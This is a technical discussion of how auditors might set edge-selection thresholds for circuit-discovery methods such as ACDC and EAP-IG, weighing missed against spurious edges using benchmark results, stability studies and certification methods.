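| ACDC | $r$ below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.8 | 3.8 to 76 | Above 76 |
| EAP | $r$ below 0.6 | 0.6 to 3.3 | 3.3 to 13 | 13 to 26 | Above 26 |

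With ACDC, the auditor should keep 10% of the edges at both example ratios. Going from 5% to 10% is worthwhile because about 21% of the added edges are true. At 10%, ACDC has found nearly all the true edges, and only 1.3% of the edges added between 10% and 20% are true. Adding those would be worthwhile only if the auditor considered a miss at least 76 times as bad as a spurious edge.

EAP's true edges are spread more widely through its list. Of the edges added between 2% and 5%, 23% are true. That share falls to 7.2% between 5% and 10%, and to 3.7% between 10% and 20%. The auditor should therefore stop at 5% for removal but continue to 20% for certification.

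EAP may have done poorly partly because of how the test models were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. EAP relies on the gradient at the clean input, so it may do better in an ordinary model. The small gradients didn't seem to hurt EAP-IG.

A convention such as "keep 5% of the edges" therefore can't suit every method, even on the same models and at the same cost ratio. At $r = 10$, 5% is right for EAP-IG and EAP but too small for ACDC, and at $r = 50$ it is too small for all three.

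### Choosing between methods

The auditor can also compare the methods with each other, using the best size for each:

| Cost ratio | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Keep nothing |
| 0.6 to 1.6 | EAP at 2% |
| 1.6 to 17 | EAP-IG at 5% |
| 17 to 27 | ACDC at 10% |
| Above 27 | EAP-IG at 10% |

EAP-IG has the lowest loss at both example ratios. At $r = 10$, its loss is 1.73, compared with 2.09 for ACDC and 3.96 for EAP. At $r = 50$, the losses are 2.46 for EAP-IG, 2.97 for ACDC and 6.69 for EAP.

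For $r$ between 17 and 27, ACDC's lead is too small to act on. At $r = 20$, its loss is 2.31, while EAP-IG's is 2.44 at 5% and 2.46 at 10%. Lowering ACDC's median recall from 0.978 to 0.971 would erase the difference. Gupta and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference in AUROC between the two methods on their own 16 models ($p \approx 0.10$). An auditor with a ratio near 20 might as well choose on convenience, which favours EAP-IG because its ranked list is easy to cut again at another size.

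The result for EAP at low ratios also looks fragile. It rests on a median precision of 0.633 in circuits that typically have room for about five edges, and other data contradict it. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* counts the errors that EAP and EAP-IG made on the 16 main InterpBench models. EAP averaged 3.08 errors per model and EAP-IG averaged 2.19, so EAP-IG was clearly better when both kinds of error were weighted equally. EAP was only slightly better than an empty circuit, which would have averaged 3.31 errors, the average number of true edges in those models.

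By contrast, EAP does much worse than EAP-IG at higher ratios. At $r = 10$, an auditor who used EAP instead of EAP-IG would more than double the loss, and changing the threshold wouldn't fix that.

### What the summary scores leave out

Most comparisons between methods reduce all of this to one score. Besides the three methods above, Tan and colleagues tested two versions of Subnetwork Probing (one masks edges, the other nodes), their own graph network, and an adaptation of PGExplainer, a tool for explaining the predictions of graph neural networks. The table compares three summary scores with the lowest loss each method can reach. AUROC is a median over the 16 pairs, calculated from all available thresholds, while average precision and CMD are means.

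| Method | AUROC | Average precision | CMD (lower is better) | Loss at $r=1$ | Loss at $r=10$ | Loss at $r=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.615 | 0.054 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 2.46 |
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.581 | 0.043 | 1.00 | 2.09 | 2.97 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.553 | 0.105 | 1.00 | 3.07 | 4.85 |
| Graph network | 0.945 | 0.489 | 0.179 | 1.00 | 3.15 | 5.55 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.509 | 0.047 | 1.00 | 3.58 | 5.58 |
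| Subnetwork Probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.352 | 0.138 | 1.00 | 3.70 | 4.62 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.487 | 0.168 | 0.81 | 3.96 | 6.69 |

(The graph network's AUROC belongs to a different version from its other figures, because validation favoured another design when the researchers used all thresholds.)

A loss of 1.00 at $r = 1$ means the best choice is to keep nothing. EAP is the only method that has a lower loss at this ratio, but it has the highest loss of the seven at the other two, so a single score cannot describe its performance.

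AUROC is particularly misleading here. With all thresholds included, EAP has the third-highest median AUROC, even though its loss at $r = 10$ is the worst in the table. When Tan and colleagues calculated AUROC from the ten fixed sizes, EAP-IG came first, followed by PGExplainer at 0.950 and the graph network at 0.946, with ACDC and EAP slightly lower. ACDC therefore ranks behind two methods whose losses at $r = 10$ are about 50% higher.

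AUROC is a poor guide here because it gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 1. EAP-IG's 5% circuit contains about 6% of the irrelevant edges, and its 10% circuit contains about 15%. An auditor choosing between them cares only about the curve between those two rates. Most of the area under the curve comes from false-positive rates above a third, which hardly matter to that choice.

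Average precision does better: it puts the three best methods at $r = 10$ in the right order, probably because it gives more weight to the top of the list. CMD, which measures how closely the circuits match the full model's behaviour, ranks edge-level Subnetwork Probing second, ahead of EAP-IG, even though its loss at $r = 10$ is twice EAP-IG's.

Tan and colleagues also measured precision and recall for circuits with no more edges than the true one:

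| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| ACDC | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Graph network | 0.534 | 0.462 |

The graph network has an AUROC of about 0.95 but misses more than half of the true edges when it can't return extra edges. Tan and colleagues describe the same pattern in link prediction, the task of guessing missing connections in a network.

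These figures can't go into the threshold calculation, because an auditor with a new model doesn't know how large the true circuit is. Knowing its size would be of limited help, because the best circuit is larger than the true one when a miss is much worse than a spurious edge and the ranking is imperfect. At $r = 10$, an EAP-IG circuit of the true size would have a loss of 4.6, compared with 1.73 for the 5% circuit. It would have a lower loss than the 5% circuit only if a miss were less than about 1.7 times as bad as a spurious edge.

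### Combining medians

Each of these losses combines a median precision with a median recall, and the two may come from different models. The median also ignores how bad the worst cases are. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* reports the number of missed and spurious edges in each model, so we can check how much these problems can affect the losses.

Together, the 16 models in that paper have 53 true edges. EAP-IG missed 26.3 of them and included 8.7 spurious ones, averaged over three runs. These are the errors per true edge, calculated in three ways:

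| Calculated from | Missed | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Actual counts | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Mean precision (0.852) and mean recall (0.491) | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Median precision (1.000) and median recall (0.500) | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The medians are accurate for missed edges but show no spurious edges, because 12 of the 16 models had none. More than half of the spurious edges came from one model, which extracts the unique tokens from a string. The medians from Tan and colleagues could be off in a similar way, though not necessarily in the same direction. If they also understate spurious edges, the thresholds above are too low. Researchers could avoid this problem by publishing the counts for each model.

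The same counts show how small circuits can be when misses are weighted no more heavily than spurious edges. Misses made up 75% of EAP-IG's errors, an average of 1.65 per model. Recovering all of them would justify including up to 16 more spurious edges per model at $r = 10$, and up to 82 at $r = 50$.

EAP-IG's 10% circuits had a median recall of 1.000 across 16 pairs, so at least nine pairs had full recall. The method may have missed true edges in the other seven. An auditor who certified all 16 models from these circuits could therefore have issued as many as seven certificates that didn't cover every true edge.

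At $r = 50$, each 1% of true edges that the circuits miss on average adds 0.5 to the loss, so an average of just over 1% would raise EAP-IG's loss above the 2.97 calculated for ACDC. The choice of circuit size is less sensitive to missed edges. Even if the 20% circuits missed nothing, they would be better than the 10% circuits only if the 10% circuits missed more than 7.2% of the true edges on average. To reach that average, the circuits for the seven uncertain pairs would have to miss about 16% each.

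### Stated sizes and actual sizes

A "5% circuit" in these figures is larger than its name suggests. Discovery methods score the query, key and value inputs of an attention head separately, and the stated size is a limit on that finer count. But Gupta and colleagues trained their models to match whole heads, so each head can work through any of its three inputs, and nobody knows which of them belongs to the circuit. The evaluation therefore counts the whole connection from an earlier component to a head as selected if the method selects any one of the head's inputs from that component.

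The base rate, recall and precision together give the approximate size after merging:

$$\text{share of edges kept} = \text{base rate} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

EAP-IG's circuits contain about 11% of the merged edges at a stated size of 5%, and about 20% at a stated size of 10%. An auditor who reviews whole connections should therefore expect roughly twice as much work as the stated size implies. Stated sizes also aren't comparable across methods, since ACDC's circuits contain only about 16% of the merged edges at a stated size of 10%.

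Merging can also make a method look more accurate than it is. If the mechanism uses a head's value input but the method selects only its query input, the method still gets credit for finding the connection. *Scalable Circuit Learning* can't show how often this happens, since its counts come from the same benchmark, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured a similar effect in the Pythia language models. Accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62 when the researchers kept only a core set of edges, and rose to between 0.51 and 0.99 when they kept every outgoing edge of any component in the core. An auditor who needs to know exactly which inputs matter should expect lower recall than these tables report.

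The ten fixed sizes are also coarse. In the median model, 5% allows 13 edges and the next size, 10%, allows 26. If the true edges that EAP-IG misses at 5% rank immediately after that cut, a slightly larger circuit would include nearly all of them with few extra spurious edges, and it would be better than both published sizes at either example ratio. If they rank just before the 10% cut, the choice of size stays the same. An auditor with the full ranked lists for the test models could check where these edges rank and set the threshold at a particular rank.

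## How far a benchmark curve carries over to another model

When EAP-IG kept 10% of the edges, it found every true edge in the median test model of Tan and colleagues. This doesn't guarantee the same result on a new model. Tests on 16 small models can't show that a method never misses an edge, and the new model may differ from those models in ways that change the best threshold.

### Few models and few true edges

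Suppose that a method finds all 18 true edges of one circuit, the median size in those models. This could easily be luck, because a method that misses 5% of true edges would still find all 18 about 40% of the time. If a method finds $n$ edges out of $n$, and each find is independent of the others, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 18 edges, this upper bound is 15%. Showing that recall is at least 99% takes 299 true edges without a single miss. (The 18 counts edges before the benchmark merges each head's inputs, so the bound is really a little looser.)

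Engineers who inspect aircraft and spacecraft parts for cracks use the same arithmetic. They commonly qualify an inspection method by requiring it to find 29 flaws out of 29. A method that detected only 90% of flaws would pass less than 5% of the time, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$.

Edges in the same circuit aren't independent, though. A method that misses one input to an attention head may well miss the others for the same reason. Survey statisticians correct for this by counting a clustered sample as a smaller one. With $m$ edges per model and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, $n$ edges are worth roughly $n / (1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Suppose that a method found every true edge in 16 models with 18 true edges each:

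| Correlation within a model | Equivalent number of independent edges | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 288 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 47 | 6.1% |
| 1 | 16 | 17% |

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for circuit discovery, so even a perfect score on the whole benchmark would leave the miss rate uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

For certification, where even one miss matters, counting models makes more sense than counting edges. The published medians are consistent with EAP-IG's 10% circuits being incomplete in at most seven of the 16 test models. If seven were incomplete, the 95% upper bound on the share of comparable models with an incomplete circuit is 67%.

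An auditor could borrow the engineers' test and ask for complete circuits in 29 models out of 29, but the benchmark is too small. Tan and colleagues treat two models as related if, for example, their programs have the same structure or their circuits match, and their 41 usable models fall into only 23 unrelated groups. Adding more is hard. When they tried 30 further programs, 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour and one program took too long to compile, which left eight.

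### When true edges are rarer

The median test model has a base rate of 5.7%, but the base rate in a large language model is probably lower. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the hand-found IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, about 3% of the total. On the task about the years of a war, ACDC kept only 0.2% of the edges, although it may have missed some that belong to the circuit.

Suppose that EAP-IG's recall and false-positive rate at each setting stay the same while the base rate falls. There are then more irrelevant edges for every true one, so precision drops and each extra true edge costs more:

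| Base rate | Precision at the 5% setting | Precision at the 10% setting | The 5% setting beats keeping nothing if $r$ exceeds | The 10% setting beats the 5% setting if $r$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.48 | 0.29 | 1.1 | 20 |
| 3.2% | 0.33 | 0.18 | 2.0 | 37 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.06 | 6.6 | 120 |
| 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.03 | 13 | 240 |
| 0.2% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 33 | 610 |

At a base rate of 0.5%, both example decisions change. An auditor removing a harmful mechanism, with a cost ratio $r$ of 10, should keep nothing instead of using the 5% setting. For certification, where $r$ is 50, the 5% setting replaces the 10% setting.

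In GPT-2 small, a base rate of 0.5% would mean about 160 true edges. The 5% setting would miss about 12 of them and include 2,000 spurious edges, while the 10% setting would miss none and include 4,800 spurious edges. At an hour per edge, the auditor would spend 2,800 more hours reviewing edges at the 10% setting to avoid misses worth about 580 hours.

The threshold depends on the cost ratio $r$ multiplied by $\pi/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the base rate. Overestimating the base rate by a factor of ten therefore has about the same effect as overestimating the cost ratio by a factor of ten. For a new model, the base rate may be just as uncertain as the cost ratio.

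The calculation could be too pessimistic because it assumes that irrelevant edges score as high relative to true ones in a large model as in a small one. A large model may have many edges that do almost nothing on a given task. Hanna and colleagues recovered 85% of GPT-2's performance with 1–2% of its edges, which would be surprising if finding most of the true edges meant accepting 6% of all irrelevant ones. But a circuit can be faithful without being complete, so their result doesn't show that the calculation is too pessimistic.

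### From test models to ordinary ones

The test models also differ from ordinary language models in size and design. Even the largest has less than a twentieth as many edges as GPT-2 small. None has normalisation layers, which rescale what each component reads by an amount that depends on the input. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models of this kind.

Performance can drop on held-out models even within the benchmark. Tan and colleagues tried 46 versions of their graph network, which learns from models with known circuits. The version they selected had a mean AUROC of 0.942 in cross-validation and 0.903 on the held-out models. Another version fell from 0.931 to 0.796. EAP-IG doesn't learn from other models, so it should be less prone to such drops, but an auditor who tunes its threshold on test models still relies on that threshold carrying over to the model being audited.

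The ranking of methods may not carry over either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares ACDC and EAP-IG on the Pythia language models, using a task where the model sees a random sequence of words twice and must continue the second copy. In models with at least 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy. EAP-IG's circuits of the same size recovered only 2–15%, and EAP-IG needed 2 to 5 times as many edges to recover half.

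On the test models, by contrast, EAP-IG had the lower loss at both example cost ratios. The two comparisons measure different things, since a circuit can contain most of the true edges and still fail because it lacks one that every path needs. The researchers also note that EAP-IG's circuits can be disconnected. Even so, an auditor who chose EAP-IG for its benchmark results would get a poor circuit for this task if it were the same size as ACDC's.

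### Errors in the reference circuit

Testing on an ordinary model with a hand-found circuit would avoid these differences, but that circuit may be wrong, as Conmy and colleagues warned. Such errors can make a method look worse or better than it is.

Suppose a mechanism has 100 true edges, and researchers found 80 of them and added 20 irrelevant ones. A method that returned exactly the 100 true edges would have a measured precision and recall of only 80%. If the researchers had instead found 80 true edges and added no irrelevant ones, a method that returned the same 80 would have a measured recall of 100%, although it missed a fifth of the mechanism.

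The second error is worse for safety and quite plausible. Researchers find circuits by ablation, and discovery methods either use ablation or estimate its effects, so both the researchers and the methods are likely to miss a backup head that stays inactive until another head fails.

The IOI circuit's list of edges may also be incomplete. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* notes that the circuit's published score came from ablating heads outside the circuit, which leaves every connection between the circuit's own heads intact. Some of those connections aren't on the list. If the behaviour needs them, a benchmark that uses this circuit as the correct answer will wrongly count them as spurious whenever a method finds them.

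Models with built-in circuits largely avoid this problem, but the measured curve still depends on how the method ablates edges. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny compiled models whose circuits are known exactly. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any positive threshold when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from corrupted inputs. An auditor should therefore use the same kind of ablation on the new model as on the test models.

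### Circuits that change with the data

A discovery method can also return different circuits for the same model and task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much EAP-IG's circuits vary in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using IOI, the task about years and a grammatical agreement task. They drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and ran the method on every one. They also tried newly generated data and paraphrased prompts. Overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit, and circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers:

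| What changed | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| The dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| The wording | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did. Part of the gap may come from the choice of tasks, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the agreement task.

An auditor can use overlap to estimate the minimum number of errors without knowing the true circuit. If there is one true circuit, any edge that appears in only one of two circuits is either spurious in that circuit or missing from the other. Two circuits of 100 edges with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72 edges and differ on about 56, so they contain at least 28 errors each on average. At $r = 50$, those 28 errors would cost between 28, if all are spurious edges, and 1,400, if all are misses. The true number of errors may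 be higher, because both circuits can include the same spurious edge or miss the same true one.

Some of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, the effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average. EAP's estimates often varied by more than their average. An edge scoring near the threshold can therefore easily end up on either side of it.

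The choice of settings mattered even more in some cases. In one version of Llama, changing how EAP-IG combined scores and replaced activations reduced the overlap with a reference circuit to 0.086. On IOI, a related method had an overlap of 0.071. But these circuits had only 3 to 33 edges, and the IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits that perform a task this badly are weak evidence of the variation among larger circuits.

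Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean overlap under resampling is above 0.8, which would rule out many of the circuits in their study. The resamples could be more useful for setting a threshold if they were used to score each edge. An auditor could count how many resampled circuits contain each edge, measure on test models what share of the edges with each count are true, and apply the cost rule to those shares.

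Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of the noise to how EAP-IG averages gradients. As the input moves from corrupted to clean in $K$ steps, an activation $a$ may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. EAP-IG gives each step's gradient the same weight. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step:

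$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a_K - a_0}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_k} \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (a_{k+1} - a_k) \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_k}$$

Wu and colleagues prove that when several branches simply add up, CEAP always ranks them by the effect of ablating each one. EAP-IG may not, so it can put two edges in the wrong order even when they aren't redundant.

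To test stability, researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped across sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness. An auditor who switched to CEAP would still have to measure its precision and recall on models with known circuits, because EAP-IG's curve wouldn't apply.

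### Circuits that change with the wording

More data can reduce sampling noise, but it doesn't help if the model uses different circuits for different sentences. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on the agreement task in GPT-2 small. The prompts used templates such as "The book from the shops" and "The books that the teacher". The circuits formed two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost no shared edges between them.

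This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing, probably because they averaged scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

Averaging can also hide edges that matter. Suppose an edge affects refusals only when a request is phrased as a story, and stories make up 5% of the auditor's prompts. Its average score will be a twentieth of its score on stories alone, so it may fall below a threshold it would otherwise easily pass. If the auditor used no stories, the edge might score zero, and no threshold would recover it. A benchmark wouldn't show this, because it tests each method on the kind of prompt its circuit was built to handle.

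In the simplest case, a model uses two circuits of equal size, with no shared edges, for two kinds of prompt. A method that recovers all of one circuit and none of the other has a recall of 100% on the prompts it was run on and 50% for the behaviour as a whole. The auditor can run the method separately on each kind of prompt and combine the results, but can't test every possible wording.

Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be challenging, but in the conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* they call it impossible. Their experiments support the weaker claim, since two groups of circuits would be manageable and nobody knows how quickly the number of groups grows as the wording becomes more varied.

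The problem also affects steering. In one example, Wu and colleagues took from one prompt a circuit that should encourage plural verbs, but applying it to another prompt made the model favour singular verbs. They also examined sparse models, trained with most weights at zero to make their circuits smaller. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. Sparse models may therefore reuse the same components for many purposes, which would make their behaviour harder to change selectively.

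Checking a circuit on individual prompts can be misleading too. On one prompt described by Wu and colleagues, a 31-edge circuit had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, where 0 is perfect, and adding more edges raised the score to about 80. Such extreme values mostly occur when the full model barely prefers the right answer, because that preference is the score's denominator. An auditor can't infer from such a value alone that the larger circuit is worse.

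### When behaviour stays the same but the edges change

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides the most direct evidence on how much a threshold matters in ordinary models. The study ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It used words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture, and ran each extraction three times with different words, producing 75 circuits.

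The researchers tested whether edges that ACDC found for only one band were specialized for that band. They added these edges to a core that all the circuits shared and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band, so the edges were mostly general-purpose. Moving to the next higher or lower threshold changed the circuits' size by a factor of two to three, but changed this percentage by at most 5.5 points.

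The researchers reasonably conclude that their result doesn't depend on the threshold, but the same numbers are less reassuring for an auditor who needs to know which edges belong to the mechanism. The average circuit in the largest model has about 2,250 edges, so a circuit two to three times that size has 2,250 to 4,500 more. Each extra edge is either spurious in the larger circuit or missing from the smaller one. At $r = 50$, the auditor should include the extra edges if more than 2% of them belong to the mechanism, and a stable measure of behaviour can't show whether that many do.

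Repeated extractions raise the same problem. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, yet each performed just as well on the other's test data. Any one of these circuits is enough to reproduce the behaviour. One may also be enough to remove it, because corrupting a single circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and almost to zero in the rest. Certification is harder because all the interchangeable edges need review. Going by the reported overlaps, three extractions from the largest model together contain about 1.7 to 1.8 times as many edges as one.

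Edges that appear in only one extraction can still help to produce the behaviour, even though ACDC often selects others that serve the same function. Around 90% of the edges specific to one band appeared in only one extraction. Yet in the largest model, adding band-specific edges to the shared core raised accuracy by 76 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the same number of random edges. An auditor who kept only the edges found for at least three of the five sets of words would recover nearly all of the circuit's accuracy but leave most of these alternatives unreviewed.

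## What guarantees and follow-up tests say about components left out

A benchmark curve gives average error rates for other models. Some newer methods instead offer a guarantee about the particular circuit they return, sometimes with a mathematical proof. Before relying on a guarantee, an auditor should check whether it limits missed components or spurious ones, because limiting one error can make the other more common.

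### Certifying that a circuit is stable

Since circuits vary with the sample of prompts, one remedy is to run a method on many versions of the dataset and keep what the runs agree on. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, attach a proof to this idea. They delete each example from the dataset with probability $q$, run any discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. Each run counts as a vote on every component. With $\tau$ as the required share of votes (not the ACDC threshold of the same name), a component gets one of three outcomes:

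- "In", if more than $\tau$ of the runs include it.
- "Out", if more than $\tau$ of the runs exclude it.
- "Abstain", if neither side reaches $\tau$.

Only the "in" components go into the circuit. The guarantee is that up to $d$ edits to the dataset, each adding, deleting or replacing one example, can't reverse an "in" or "out" decision, where

$$d = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log q} \right\rfloor$$

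Replacing $d$ examples can change a run only if at least one of them survives the deletion, which has probability $1 - q^d$. The share of votes can't change by more than that, so a component with a share of $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as $\tau - (1 - q^d) \ge 0.5$. Solving for $d$ gives the formula. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $q = 0.6$, it gives 1.17, which rounds down to one replacement. With $q = 0.99$, it gives 59.

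Tolerating 59 edits is not very impressive, because each run uses so little data that editing the data is bound to have little effect. The language experiments used 100 prompts per task, so at a 99% deletion rate the average run keeps one prompt and about 37% of runs keep none. The proof also supports a slightly weaker claim than the theorem states. A component that starts with 95% of the votes could fall to just over 50% after 59 edits. It would still have a majority, but the rule would abstain and leave it out.

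Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to EAP-IG in GPT-2 small. They compared the certified circuits with ordinary EAP-IG circuits, taking each at the size where it was most accurate:

| Task | Fewer edges on ordinary prompts | Fewer edges on prompts with distracting text |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 58% | 40% |
| Harder version of IOI | 38% | 2% |
| Years of a war | 75% | 80% |

Both kinds of circuit had 100% accuracy on ordinary prompts. With distracting text, the certified circuits did at least as well as the others, and on the harder version of IOI they scored 91% compared with the others' 85%. The 80% reduction took the circuit from about 1,300 edges to 260. For each task, the researchers chose the best of nine settings using the same accuracy results they reported, which probably overstates the certified circuits' performance a little.

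These results are good for anyone who wants a compact circuit, but the procedure certifies stability rather than recall. If EAP-IG scores a dormant backup near zero in every run, the backup gets no votes and the rule marks it "out" with full confidence. Anani and colleagues warn that people could mistake a certified explanation for a complete one.

In their experiments on image classifiers, a circuit could score well while lacking everything the model uses to rule a label out. They searched for a separate circuit for each class of object and measured its accuracy only on images of that class. On one set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. But a circuit that gave every image the label of its assigned class would score 100% on this measure.

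### When the votes are split

The procedure leaves out the components on which it abstains, so it treats uncertain components as absent. Nikankin and colleagues made the same choice when they dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples. In one image classifier, with 50 images per class, the abstention rate rose to between 50% and 75% as the researchers required tolerance of more edits, but it stayed below 30% with 500 images per class.

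Correcting for testing many components at once makes abstention even more likely. With 32,491 edges, 1,000 runs, $\tau = 0.95$ and a 0.1% chance of any wrong certificate, an edge needs at least 984 votes to be included in the circuit. An edge found in 970 runs would be left out.

When missing an edge is much worse than keeping an unnecessary one, an auditor can use the same votes to keep every edge that isn't marked "out". Suppose the rule abstains on 60 edges. Keeping them all is worthwhile at a cost ratio of 10 if at least six belong in the circuit, and at a ratio of 50 if at least two do. The votes take little computation. By storing the scores for each image, Anani and colleagues did 1,000 runs in 2.4 times the time of one.

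They tested circuits that kept every neuron with more than half of the votes, and these were less accurate than the certified ones. However, they used the same accuracy measure, which can improve when a circuit loses components that count against a label.

### Proving that a circuit is faithful

A circuit that matches the model on every tested input may still fail on the inputs in between. Hadad and colleagues rule this out for a continuous region, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by less than a set amount. They join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input, then run a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. A similar construction can prove that the circuit's output stays close to the model's whatever values the omitted components take across a region of inputs.

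They tested this on four small vision networks. Their search starts from the whole network and removes one component at a time as long as the circuit still passes. The table compares circuits that had to pass on sampled inputs with circuits that had to pass the proof:

| Task | Components in the network | Circuit size with sampling | Sampled circuits that held over the whole region | Circuit size with proof |
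|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

On every task, more than half of the sampled circuits failed somewhere in the region. The proven circuits all held throughout it, with only 0.7 to 3.3 more components on average. The proof therefore limits one kind of miss, which is leaving out a component that the model needs for some input in the region. Proving a circuit took 3 to 50 minutes, while sampling took less than a second, and current verifiers can't handle large language models.

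A proof of faithfulness doesn't limit how many redundant components a circuit misses, and asking for the smallest circuit makes such misses more likely. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality. They illustrate these with the full six-component network behind the earlier XOR example. In that network, $v_1$ outputs $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ both output $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ both output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $v_6$ always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network returns $x_2$.

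| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit is faithful | $v_1$ |

The circuit with the strongest guarantee is $v_1$ alone. But either copy of $x_1$ combined with either copy of $x_1 \oplus x_2$ also gives $x_2$, so four other circuits compute the same output without $v_1$. An auditor who reviewed only the provably smallest circuit would not examine the other four.

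Removing $v_1$ wouldn't expose them either, because the other components cancel each other out. The output would always be 0, so $v_1$ would look like the whole mechanism. If later training also silenced $v_2$ and $v_4$, $v_3$ and $v_5$ would bring the behaviour back.

### Using blocking sets to find alternatives

Part of the same theory could help an auditor find such alternatives. Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a group of components that no faithful circuit can leave out entirely, so every faithful circuit contains at least one member of every blocking set. They assume that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Under this assumption, the smallest set of components that includes a member of every blocking set is the smallest faithful circuit. The assumption fails for the XOR network but holds under certain combinations of their proofs.

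Suppose a behaviour needs component $C$ and either $A$ or $B$. The blocking sets with no surplus members are $\{C\}$ and $\{A, B\}$, so the smallest faithful circuits are $\{A, C\}$ and $\{B, C\}$. Hadad and colleagues want one of these circuits. An auditor who wants every component that can take part should keep $A$, $B$ and $C$, which are all the members of both blocking sets.

The difficulty is the number of groups to check. In the network with 31 neurons, Hadad and colleagues stopped at groups of three, of which there are 4,495. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and about 528 million pairs of edges. Exposing all the documented backups on IOI could require removing 11 heads together.

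### Family-wise error

Another kind of guarantee comes from statistical testing. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* (2026) describes a method that selects edges by their marginal contribution, using a single threshold for the whole network. The method adds a statistical threshold to control family-wise error, the chance of wrongly rejecting at least one null hypothesis in a set of tests.

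The null hypothesis determines which error the paper's guarantee limits. If the null is that an edge has no effect, a wrong rejection adds a spurious edge. The paper's stated concern with "ghost" components, which fail under intervention, suggests that it uses this null. Its guarantee would then limit spurious edges but not missed ones.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose GPT-2 small has 160 true edges, a base rate of about 0.5%. The measured effect of a true edge averages three standard errors, that of an irrelevant edge averages zero, and both vary normally with a standard deviation of one standard error. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For a 5% family-wise error rate, an edge then needs a measured effect of at least 4.67 standard errors:

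| Cutoff, in standard errors | Missed | Spurious | Loss at $r=10$ | Loss at $r=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.67 (5% family-wise error) | 152 | 0 | 1,520 | 7,600 |
| 2.50 (cost rule for $r=10$) | 49 | 200 | **690** | 2,650 |
| 1.97 (cost rule for $r=50$) | 24 | 798 | 1,038 | **1,998** |
| 1.64 (5% error for each edge) | 14 | 1,617 | 1,757 | 2,317 |

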